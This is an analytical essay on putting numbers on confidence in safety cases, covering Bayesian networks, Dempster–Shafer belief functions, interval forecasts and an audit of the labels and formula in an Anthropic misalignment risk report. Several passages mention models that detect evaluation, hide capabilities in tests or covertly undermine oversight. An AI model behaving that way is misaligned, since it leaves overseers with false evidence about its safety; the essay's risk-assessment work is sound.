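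Many people who work with safety cases distrust these calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 interview study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, who asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in a case. Thirteen opposed quantitative methods, one favoured them, and five had no view or an unclear one. The critics doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence or that the results would be trustworthy. At most two of the 19 mentioned Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

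The interviews covered a small sample of nineteen people, whose opinions don't measure how accurate the methods are. Graydon and Holloway made that objection to a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one of the methods would improve assessments, and it applies equally to a survey with the opposite result. But the interviews suggest that a developer who publishes only a calculated confidence will have trouble persuading experienced reviewers.

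### When claims share a cause

The one favourable practitioner had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities the networks require. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow runs from one fact to another that depends on it. The assessor gives the probability of each fact for every combination of states of the facts it directly depends on, and software calculates the remaining probabilities.

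An assessor needs a network when subclaims depend on one another in ways a simple chain can't represent, particularly when one mistake could make several of them false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of testing software against a specification. Programmers write the system from the specification, and testers use the same document to build the "oracle", which decides whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, the system may well be wrong too, and so may the oracle that should have caught the error.

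They suppose that:

- the specification is correct with a probability of 99%;
- the system is correct with a probability of 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't;
- the oracle is correct with a probability of 95% if the specification is correct, and 2% if it isn't;
- an incorrect system passes its tests 5% of the time with a correct oracle, and 30% of the time with a bad one.

The oracle has about a 94% probability of being correct. If its correctness were independent of the system's, an incorrect system would pass with a probability of 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 30%, or about 6.5%. But when a system is incorrect, there is a one-in-three chance that the specification is the cause, and then the oracle is almost certainly incorrect too. An incorrect system therefore passes about 14% of the time, more than twice as often. Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, but that would require an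 incorrect oracle to pass an incorrect system more than 80% of the time, and the figure in their table is 30%. The mismatch is easy to find because they published the inputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby also add a check on whether the specification is clear enough to test, which a correct specification is much more likely to pass than an incorrect one. By their published figures, the chance that an incorrect system passes falls to about 8% if the specification must pass this check before testing.

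They describe the probabilities as "plucked from the air" and value the exercise mainly for showing which relationships matter. Software cannot derive the network from the safety case, because the argument tree has no arrows between subclaims, so somebody has to think of the shared causes. AI safety cases have many possible shared causes. For example, a model that can tell when it is being evaluated might behave well in tests of its intentions and hide its abilities in tests of what it can do. Two subclaims that look like diverse evidence would then fail together, and multiplying the doubts would greatly overstate the confidence they justify.

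### The risk if the argument is wrong

A decision-maker also needs to know how much harm to expect if the argument fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

*R* = *P*(ok) × *R*(ok) + (1 − *P*(ok)) × *R*(not ok).

*P*(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*(ok) is the risk if it is, and *R*(not ok) is the risk if it isn't. The first section used the same sum, with a claimed chance of harm of at most 1%. When the claimed risk is much smaller than 1%, doubt about the argument can account for almost all of the total risk.

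Suppose a safety case concludes that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and they put the chance at 1% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000. This is 51 times the figure in the safety case, and 98% of the overall chance comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table shows what the developer would gain by improving each part.

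| Change | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.051% |
| Claimed risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 0.050% |
| Confidence in the argument rises from 95% to 99% | 0.011% |
| Risk if the argument is wrong falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.006% |

Making the claimed risk ten times smaller has almost no effect. Finding and fixing flaws in the argument helps much more, as do precautions that would limit the damage if the argument failed, such as being able to withdraw the model quickly.

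Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) derived the same formula for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk in *Probing the Improbable*, using the safety of particle colliders as their test case. They point out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster happened, the argument would almost certainly turn out to have been flawed.

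Ord and colleagues reason that when an argument for an extremely small probability is flawed, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. Correcting for possible flaws hardly matters for moderate probabilities. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error makes little difference to an estimate of 10%.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate, so

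*P*(ok) = *P*(theory) × *P*(model given theory) × *P*(calculations).

"Probing the Improbable" also uses a conditional chain, but treats errors in calculation as independent of the rest. It cites hospitals, where staff have every reason to be careful but still get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and considers a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation reasonable for risk analysts. For whole papers, one statistical estimate suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Arguments about AI systems have a much shorter track record than those in medicine or physics, so there is little reason to assume that they are more reliable.

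A second argument that is independent of the first reduces the risk that a flaw in the first leaves the top claim unsupported. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be flawed in only one in a million cases. Two safety cases that rely on the same evaluations would offer much less protection.

*R*(not ok) is usually the hardest part to estimate, because the argument that would normally justify a figure is the one that has failed. The rules for combining confidence help somewhat with *P*(ok). As long as the risk is higher when the argument is wrong, underestimating *P*(ok) makes the total risk too high, so the sum of doubts gives a cautious upper limit on the risk. If the sum puts *P*(ok) at 0%, as it did for the shutdown claim, the limit is *R*(not ok), and the argument does not lower the risk estimate.

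The formula can also be used in reverse to find how much confidence a decision requires. To keep the total risk in the example to no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, a company would need at least 99.1% confidence in the argument. Even if the whole safety case had only seven components, like the fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied, the company would need about 99.87% confidence in each.

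## Intervals and degrees of belief in place of a single probability

To estimate the risk that remains if a safety argument is wrong, an assessor may have to put a probability on something about which there is almost no evidence. Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand a single number in such cases. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) gives the example of drawing a ball from an urn of coloured balls, with no other information. Someone who divides the possibilities into red and not red might put the probability of red at a half, while someone who divides them into red, blue and other colours might say a third, and neither figure comes from evidence about the urn.

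Walley would let the assessor state a lower and an upper probability. Dempster–Shafer theory also uses two numbers, called belief and plausibility. The statistician Arthur Dempster began the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends belief and plausibility for discussing AI catastrophes, where he thinks ignorance matters more than randomness. In both approaches, the gap between the two numbers provides some of the information that a separate confidence rating would.

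### Belief, plausibility and mass

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He gives three answers about the next roll:

- The belief that it will be a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides certainly have none.
- A reasonable probability estimate is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

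In Dempster–Shafer theory, the assessor divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible outcomes. Mass on a set represents evidence that the true outcome is in the set, without favouring any outcome in it. For the die, the mass is 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on "star or blank". The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets in which every outcome makes the claim true. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets in which at least one outcome makes it true, which equals 1 minus the belief that the claim is false. If all the mass is on single outcomes, belief and plausibility are the same number, an ordinary probability.

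*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves the claim. For the die, this is the chance of rolling a side the observer already knows has a star.

A full assessment can need many judgments, because three outcomes form seven non-empty sets and ten outcomes form 1,023. Lemmer, quoted in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, expects belief functions to be much harder to elicit than probabilities, which are already hard to elicit.

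### Sets of probability distributions

Walley's approach can start from whatever judgments the assessor can make. In his example, someone thinks that a football team will probably not win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. Many probability distributions fit these judgments. The lower probability of an outcome is the smallest probability that any of these distributions gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The resulting intervals are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, and 0 to 1/3 for a loss.

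Someone who has to choose one distribution might choose the most even one that fits the three judgments, which gives each result a probability of one third. But someone who knew nothing about the match would choose the same distribution, so the judgments would have made no difference.

For the die, the two approaches agree. The unseen sides have between zero and three stars, so the probability of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. In the football example they don't agree, because producing those intervals would require a mass of −1/12 on "win, draw or loss", and masses can't be negative.

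### Two triplets with the same probability

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, *I* is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief in a catastrophe is *C*, and its plausibility is *C* + *I*. He calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance and rescales *C* and *N* to add up to 1. So [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%, although the first expert claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing.

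In a footnote, Lohn describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. But an expert who split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would get *C* + *I*/2, which is usually a different number.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | *C*/(*C* + *N*) | *C* + *I*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
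| [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 20% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the available evidence. That is reasonable for the die if the three visible sides are a random sample. The third triplet is like a 1,000-sided die with only four sides visible, one of which has a star. If one more of those four had a star, the estimate would rise from 25% to 50%. In the last row, which is one of Lohn's own triplets, the expert has modest evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, and the formula gives the catastrophe a probability of 100%.

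The formula also affects Lohn's account of why experts disagree. In his example, two groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, yet their belief in catastrophe could be the same. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. But if the sceptics split their ignorance equally between the two outcomes, their probability would be 25%, not 0.1%. The difference between knowing a lot and knowing little is real, but asking experts for *C* and *N* directly is safer than working them out from a probability.

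### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's patient

Dempster's rule combines two independent bodies of evidence. It multiplies the mass on each set in the first by the mass on each set in the second, and assigns the product to the set of outcomes they share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the total conflict, *K*, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − *K*.

Lohn gives the example of two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, they can't both be right, so the product of their reliabilities, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, is counted as conflict. That leaves 0.20 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.05 for ignorance. Dividing each by their total, 0.40, gives 50% for Mustard, 37.5% for Plum and 12.5% for ignorance.

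The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and assigns the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also assigns 1% to a tumour. Because a tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, the rule assigns it a belief of 100%, although both thought it very unlikely. The table compares some alternatives.

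| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Yager's rule: count conflict as ignorance | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Dempster's rule, treating each doctor as 99% reliable | 49% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Logarithmic pooling: geometric mean, rescaled | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Bayes' theorem would also make the tumour certain if the doctors' zeros were correct and their evidence independent. Much of the problem therefore comes from the zeros, and allowing even a 1% chance that each doctor is unreliable removes most of it. Philippe Smets proposed another alternative, which leaves the conflict unassigned to indicate that the right answer may not be on the list.

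Yager's rule has its own defect, because the result can depend on the order in which the experts are combined. Suppose two experts are certain of a catastrophe and a third is certain there won't be one. Combining the first two and then adding the third gives complete ignorance. If the second and third are combined first, the result is also complete ignorance, but adding the first expert then makes the catastrophe certain.

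The choice of method for combining experts' opinions matters even when no expert is certain. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32%, the same as MYCIN's rule for two positive certainty factors. If the rest is belief that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. In this second case, Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives about 17% here.

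Bayes' theorem gives a combined probability of 4.2% if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. If they started at 1% and independent evidence raised their estimates to the same figures, the combined probability is 81%. Anyone who combines experts' estimates therefore needs to know their starting probabilities.

### When belief and plausibility are bounds

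Before Miss Scarlett speaks, the belief that Mustard is guilty is 80% and the plausibility is 100%. These are bounds on the probability of his guilt, which is 0.8 + 0.2*q*, where *q* is the chance that he is guilty when Mrs Peacock is unreliable. As Walley points out, the 80% has to be Mrs Peacock's reliability given what she has just said. A witness who is usually reliable may deserve less trust after an extraordinary accusation.

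Because *q* can vary, the same belief and plausibility values can match many probabilities. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) gives two examples with identical belief functions but different Bayesian probabilities.

Applying Dempster's rule can make the bounds wrong. Pearl gives the example of three prisoners, one of whom is guilty, with each equally likely to be the guilty one. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name an innocent man among the other two, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either man, and the probability *x* that he would name prisoner 2 is unknown. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is now *x*/(1 + *x*), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2. It would give the same result if the jailer named prisoner 3, so prisoner 1 would know before hearing the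 answer that his belief in his own guilt would rise.

Shafer (1981) distinguishes belief functions sharply from upper and lower probabilities, while *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* defends reading belief functions as lower probabilities. For someone auditing an assessment, how the numbers were produced matters more than what they are called, because belief and plausibility work as bounds if they summarise one body of evidence, but not necessarily after Dempster's rule has combined several.

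### Why Bloomfield and Rushby reject these methods

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory, including several that Graydon and Holloway tested, may suit the judgment of individual pieces of evidence. But they think these methods poorly represent the logical steps that make up the upper part of a safety case. They also object to using one method to check the logic, weigh objections and measure strength all at once. In Assurance 2.0, assessors resolve the defeaters before they calculate anything, so there should be no disbelief left to combine. Bloomfield and Rushby also take the large number of competing combination rules as a sign that nobody has settled the details.

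An example from Pearl supports the complaint about logic. In a safety-case version of it, a deployment is safe with 90% certainty if a filter works and with 70% certainty if the filter fails. Overall confidence should therefore be between 70% and 90%. The usual way of writing such rules as belief functions gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, because the deployment can be proved safe only when both rules hold.

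These objections don't apply to ordinary probability intervals, which safety cases already use. In the last section, confidence that three subclaims were all true could be anywhere from 55% to 80%, depending on how they were related. Publishing that range would be more informative than publishing the result of one rule.

### Coherence for intervals and belief functions

Walley treats a lower probability as the highest price the assessor would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and an upper probability as the lowest price at which the assessor would sell one. A set of intervals avoids sure loss if no combination of these trades loses money in every outcome. This holds whenever at least one probability distribution fits inside all the intervals. The intervals are coherent if, in addition, each endpoint of each interval is matched by at least one of the distributions that fit.

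| Harm by route A | Harm by any route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8% | 1–3% | Sure loss, because route A can't be more probable than any route |
| 2–8% | 1–5% | Avoids sure loss but is incoherent, because route A can't exceed 5% and any route can't be below 2% |
| 2–5% | 2–5% | Coherent |

An auditor can use the earlier linear program, replacing the equation for each claim with two inequalities, one for each end of the claim's interval. The auditor can then tighten any bounds that are looser than these constraints require by finding the smallest and largest probability that each claim can have. Walley calls this procedure natural extension.

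*How to assess coherent beliefs* (Petturiti and Vantaggi, 2021) extends the test to belief functions. In ordinary betting, everyone eventually learns which outcome occurred. Petturiti and Vantaggi allow for people learning only that the truth lies in some set of outcomes, and count a claim as 1 if it is true for every outcome in that set and 0 otherwise. They prove that three conditions are equivalent: suitable masses exist, no combination of bets loses in every case, and no rival scores have a lower total squared penalty in every case.

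Suppose an expert assigns a belief of 70% to a catastrophe and 50% to no catastrophe. Beliefs in opposite claims may add up to less than 100% but not more, so these are incoherent. The nearest coherent beliefs are 60% and 40%.

| What people learn | Penalty for 70% and 50% | Penalty for 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe happened | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| No catastrophe happened | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| The evidence is inconclusive | 0.74 | 0.52 |

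Updating coherent beliefs with Dempster's rule can lead to a sure loss. In an example of Walley's, a number between 1 and 10,000 comes from a fair draw with probability 99%, and from a completely unknown process with probability 1%. Whatever number appears, Dempster's rule cuts the probability of a fair draw to 0.99/10,000 divided by (0.99/10,000 + 0.01), or just under 1%. An assessor who paid $0.99 beforehand for a ticket that pays $1 if the draw is fair would then sell it for about a cent, losing about $0.98 whatever the number. This happens because the rule treats the whole 1% as if it had been concentrated on the number that appeared. Natural extension instead gives an interval from just under 1% to 100%, which is very wide because nobody knows how the unknown process chooses numbers.

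### Scoring an interval

Accuracy is harder to check than coherence. If an assessor gives 200 independent claims a probability of 10–20%, between about 20 and 40 should turn out to be true. But an assessor who answers 0–100% every time can never fail this test, so a score also has to reward narrow intervals.

Suppose someone forecasts 10–30%. One possible penalty is the average of the Brier scores of the two ends, which is 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. A plain forecast of 20% scores better in both cases (0.64 and 0.04), so the forecaster has no reason to report the interval. A more lenient penalty counts only the end closer to the outcome. Then a forecaster who believes exactly 20% can reduce the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.106 by reporting 10–30% instead, and to zero by reporting 0–100%.

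If a rule scores single probabilities by the Brier score and attaches fixed penalties to an interval, then either some single probability does at least as well as the interval whatever happens, or someone with a precise belief gains by reporting an interval instead. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, cite several such impossibility theorems and propose a way round them that involves the person who will use the forecast. That person, such as a developer, might have a policy of acting on the lowest figure in an interval, the highest or an average. The developer tells the forecaster only how likely each policy is, and the score depends on a random choice among them. A forecaster who misstates one end of the interval therefore risks a worse score if the chosen policy uses that end.

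This gives forecasters a reason to report their intervals honestly, provided they weigh their own uncertainty according to the developer's policy. Showing that an interval was right still requires a record of outcomes.

### Lindley's challenge and the replies

Lindley's 1987 challenge to the alternatives to probability included belief functions and fuzzy logic. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) still maintained that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability. His theorem about ad hoc scores is part of the case for this view.

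On Lindley's view, someone who has seen half of the die should assign probabilities to what the other half shows. One observer might think zero, one, two and three hidden stars equally likely. Another might treat each hidden side as a separate coin toss. Both give the next roll a 42% chance of a star. If a randomly chosen hidden side then turns out to have a star, the first observer moves to 56% and the second to 50%. A single probability therefore doesn't capture everything a Bayesian believes, and the full distribution can represent ignorance without a second kind of number.

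Walley answers that the choice between those two observers' assumptions is arbitrary. He disputes only the requirement that the assessor buy and sell tickets at the same price, not the rules of probability. An assessor with separate buying and selling prices can avoid sure loss just as well.

Shafer makes a more practical complaint, that the inputs for a Bayesian analysis aren't always available. *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Shafer, 1987), published in the same journal issue as Lindley's challenge, presents belief functions as using probability "in a looser way" in those cases. Shafer concedes that belief functions also need carefully designed arguments. *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment* (Shafer and Tversky) treats Bayesian theory and belief functions as different languages for weighing evidence.

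Petturiti and Vantaggi's conditions reduce to the ordinary rules of probability if people will eventually learn whether every claim is true. Lindley's case is therefore strongest for events with a date and a clear definition, such as an attack that kills more than a thousand people by 2030. The case for belief functions is stronger when judging whether a model has hidden goals, since investigators may never find out.

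Even there, someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely harm is, not how likely it is that the evidence proves harm will occur. Pearl likewise finds belief functions a rich language for describing evidence but a poor basis for decisions. If prisoner 1 would attempt an escape whenever his belief in his own guilt exceeded 40%, he would try after either answer from the jailer, so just knowing that the jailer had answered would be enough to prompt the attempt.

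### Deciding whether to deploy

Suppose releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Release is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, but the assessors can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%.

Lindley's approach requires them to settle on one probability. If they weigh the possibilities and arrive at 2%, the expected result of release is a loss of $1 billion, so the company should hold the model back.

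Walley would compare the options under every probability in the interval. Release has an expected gain of $0.9 billion at one end and an expected loss of $4 billion at the other, so the evidence doesn't favour either option and he regards both as reasonable. The interval can still rule some options out. If cheaper safeguards would save $50 million but double the risk, they would add $100 million in expected losses even at 0.1%, so the company should reject them. If further tests narrowed the interval to 0.1–0.8%, release would be the better choice at every probability in that range.

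Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. He acknowledges that experts may answer these questions no more accurately, and may do worse because they have had less practice. He also suggests that high plausibility could justify more aggressive policy. This is a poor rule on its own, because a scenario nobody has studied has a plausibility close to 100%. The answers are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If there is little evidence against a catastrophe, the company can look for tests that could provide some.

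A company that uses intervals also needs to decide in advance what to do when an interval includes the threshold. If it holds the model back by default, it must produce better evidence before release. If it releases the model by default, the public bears the risk in the meantime. Either way, publishing the interval at least lets outsiders see that the evidence did not show which side of the threshold the probability is on.

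## Auditing a published AI risk report

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic rates the danger from misaligned models with labels such as "low" and "very unlikely". Unlike most developers, it also gives a formula that connects the labels, so an outsider can check their consistency without confidential information. The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall.

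### The formula and its labels

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. The risk is the expected catastrophic harm from such computations that remains after mitigation. Anthropic divides this total into three:

total risk = covered risk + risk through other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment.

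Covered risk is harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of eight listed pathways, including undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and undermining government decisions. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI model introduced on purpose.

Covered risk has three parts of its own. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so it ought to appear in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would arise only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each part,

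remaining harm = probability × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm unmitigated.

Anthropic supports the labels with numbered claims.

| Part of covered risk | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | "Low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown severe pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No label | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
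| Unknown severe context-dependent | "Low" for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | See left | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Anthropic also argues that the risk through other pathways is low, because its threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7), and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8). Several other claims depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it isn't a term in the formula. Anthropic concludes that these claims would make covered risk very low, but rates it "low" out of caution.

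The formula is helpful for an audit because it is an accounting identity, so it has to hold whatever the true values of its terms are. The blogger thezvi, who also calls it an identity in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that it is useful because nobody knows how to measure those terms. That is a fair objection to using it to estimate the risk.

### One word for several quantities

"Low" describes harm before mitigation in Claims 2 and 4, but it describes the risk that remains after mitigation in Claim 8 and the overall rating. These two kinds of rating can't be compared directly, because mitigation that prevents most of a "low" harm might leave a "very low" risk.

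Claim 5 has a similar problem. The formula requires the fraction of harm that is unmitigated, but "likely to be mitigated" sounds like the probability that mitigation succeeds. Suppose safeguards stop nine incidents that would each have done $1 million of damage and miss one that does $91 million. They failed in only 10% of the incidents, but 91% of the harm is unmitigated. The share of incidents and the share of harm will differ whenever the worst incidents are also the hardest to stop.

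It's also unclear whether "low" excludes "very low" or only sets an upper limit. In February, Anthropic rated two of its four catastrophic risks "very low but not negligible" and one "very low". Beneath the table of ratings, it wrote that risks were "low" for each of its priority threat models, so "low" evidently included "very low" there.

The label is also ambiguous about whose risk it measures. Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk that its own systems add and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten such companies each added a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, the industry's total would be about 0.5%. Anthropic discusses both quantities, but readers can't tell which one the single word in the February summary table refers to.

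### Two illustrative readings

As thezvi points out, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. An auditor can still try different numbers for these terms and check which conclusions hold. The two readings below are invented, and Anthropic has endorsed neither. Both express expected harm in catastrophes per year, so 1% means the same expected harm as a 1% annual chance of one full catastrophe.

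| Label | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low" risk or harm | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |
| "Low" risk or harm | 0.01–0.1% | 1–5% |
| "Medium" risk or harm | 0.1–1% | 5–20% |
| "Very unlikely" | 1% | 10% |
| "Unlikely" | 5% | 25% |
| "Likely to be mitigated" | 5% of the harm remains | 30% remains |
| "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" | 25% remains | 45% remains |

The calculation also requires the expected harm if severe pervasive misalignment exists, which is the only factor without a label. The assumed value in the next table is one fifth of a catastrophe per year without mitigation.

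| Part | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.0005–0.005% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.0005–0.005% | 0.3–1.5% |
| **All covered risk** | 0.051–0.06% | 1.5–3.9% |
| Other pathways | 0.01–0.1% | 1–5% |
| Engineered | 0.01–0.1% | 1–5% |
| **Total** | 0.071–0.26% | 3.5–13.9% |

Mitigation turns the "low" harm from known misalignment into a "very low" risk on the strict reading, but may not on the loose one. That step of the argument therefore depends on numbers that Anthropic hasn't given.

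### The total and its largest part

No part of the risk can be negative, so the total can't be smaller than any one part. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total must be at least "low". thezvi makes this point about Claim 8. It holds on both readings, and on any other reading that keeps the labels in the same order.

Anthropic could reply in two ways. It could say that "low" in Claim 8 is only an upper limit, as it seems to have been in the February summary. Claim 8 would then be consistent with a "very low" total but wouldn't support it, because showing that one part of the risk is no higher than "low" can't show that the whole is lower than "low". Anthropic could also say that "very low" applied only to covered risk. This fits its use of Claim 8 to justify confining its analysis to misalignment that arises naturally. It would remove the contradiction, but a reader who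 wants to know the danger from all misalignment would still need the total.

Even for covered risk, "very low" depends on the missing label. If every other factor takes its most favourable value, the expected harm from pervasive misalignment must still be below about 4% of a catastrophe for "very low" to hold on the strict reading, or 9% on the loose one. Anthropic might be able to defend such a figure, since it argues elsewhere that current models would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe. But that argument is about context-dependent misalignment, and a model misaligned nearly everywhere would have many more chances to cause one.

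### Adding up several "low" parts

Several "low" risks can add up to one that isn't low. Two parts of 0.06% each make 0.12% on the strict reading, and two parts of 3% each make 6% on the loose reading. Both totals are "medium". The published total of "low" is possible on either reading, but only if the risks from other pathways and engineered misalignment are near the bottom of their ranges. thezvi would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", which the labels alone don't rule out.

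"Likely" steps can likewise lead to an unlikely result. Part of Claim 5 depends on a chain of four statements: a model that caused harm would make several attempts, monitoring would cover many of them, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If each step has a 95% probability given the ones before, the whole chain has a probability of 81%; at 70% each, it has 24%. So whether "likely" means 95% or 70%, four "likely" steps don't establish a "likely" conclusion. As with the shutdown claim, the product is only a lower bound, here because something outside the chain might also prevent the harm.

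The arithmetic is more favourable to Claim 3, because each piece of evidence supports the claim directly instead of being one step in a chain. Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that the models have severe pervasive misalignment. Experience with earlier models suggests that it is "unlikely", and so does the alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's behaviour. Experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does the training process used for these models. Anthropic argues that the four reasons together make it "very unlikely".

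Suppose someone starts at 50%, and each "unlikely" reason alone would lower this to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If the four reasons, two of each kind, are independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives a probability of 1.8%, so weak reasons can support a strong conclusion. If the second "unlikely" reason repeats the first, the result is 6.8%, nearly four times as high. The reasons here share a premise, which causes the same problem that shared prompts caused when MYCIN's rule combined two evaluations.

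### The premise most claims share

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate it and mitigate its behaviour. The premise matters because much of the evidence is that Anthropic has not observed severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, or covert misalignment in the current ones. This is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment.

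Bayes' theorem shows how reassuring a clean test result should be. Suppose the probability of severe misalignment is 10% before any testing, and the tests never give false positives. A clean result then lowers the probability to 1.1% if the tests would detect such misalignment 90% of the time, but only to 5.3% if they would detect it half the time.

Claim 1 therefore affects Claims 2, 3 and 4, which infer that something is rare or mild from its absence, and Claims 5 and 6, which rely on detection. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and lists this possibility as a limitation of the report.

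A shared premise can make multiplication misleading. In this invented example, the averages match the strict reading of Claims 3 and 6.

| | No strong covert capabilities (95%) | Strong covert capabilities (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of pervasive misalignment | 0.5% | 10.5% | 1% |
| Fraction of harm unmitigated | 21% | 100% | 25% |
| Product of the two | 0.105% | 10.5% | 0.62% |

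Multiplying the two averages gives 0.25%, but the correct figure is 0.62%, about two and a half times as much, because both factors are high in the same cases. Multiplying averages also understates the risk under the loose reading. If there is a 25% chance of strong covert capabilities, the probability of misalignment is 4% without them and 28% with them, and the unmitigated fraction is 30% without them and 90% with them, then the averages are 10% and 45%. These multiply to 4.5%, but the correct figure is 7.2%.

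The formula is correct when used with the fraction unmitigated given that pervasive misalignment exists, which in the strict example is 0.62% divided by 1%, or 62%. An assessor who estimated that fraction directly would get the right product, but could no longer describe the harm as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". thezvi rejects Claim 6 for essentially this reason, arguing that if pervasive misalignment is present and unknown, detection has already failed, so mitigation has probably failed too. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", and relies more on such misalignment being improbable than on its ability to contain it.

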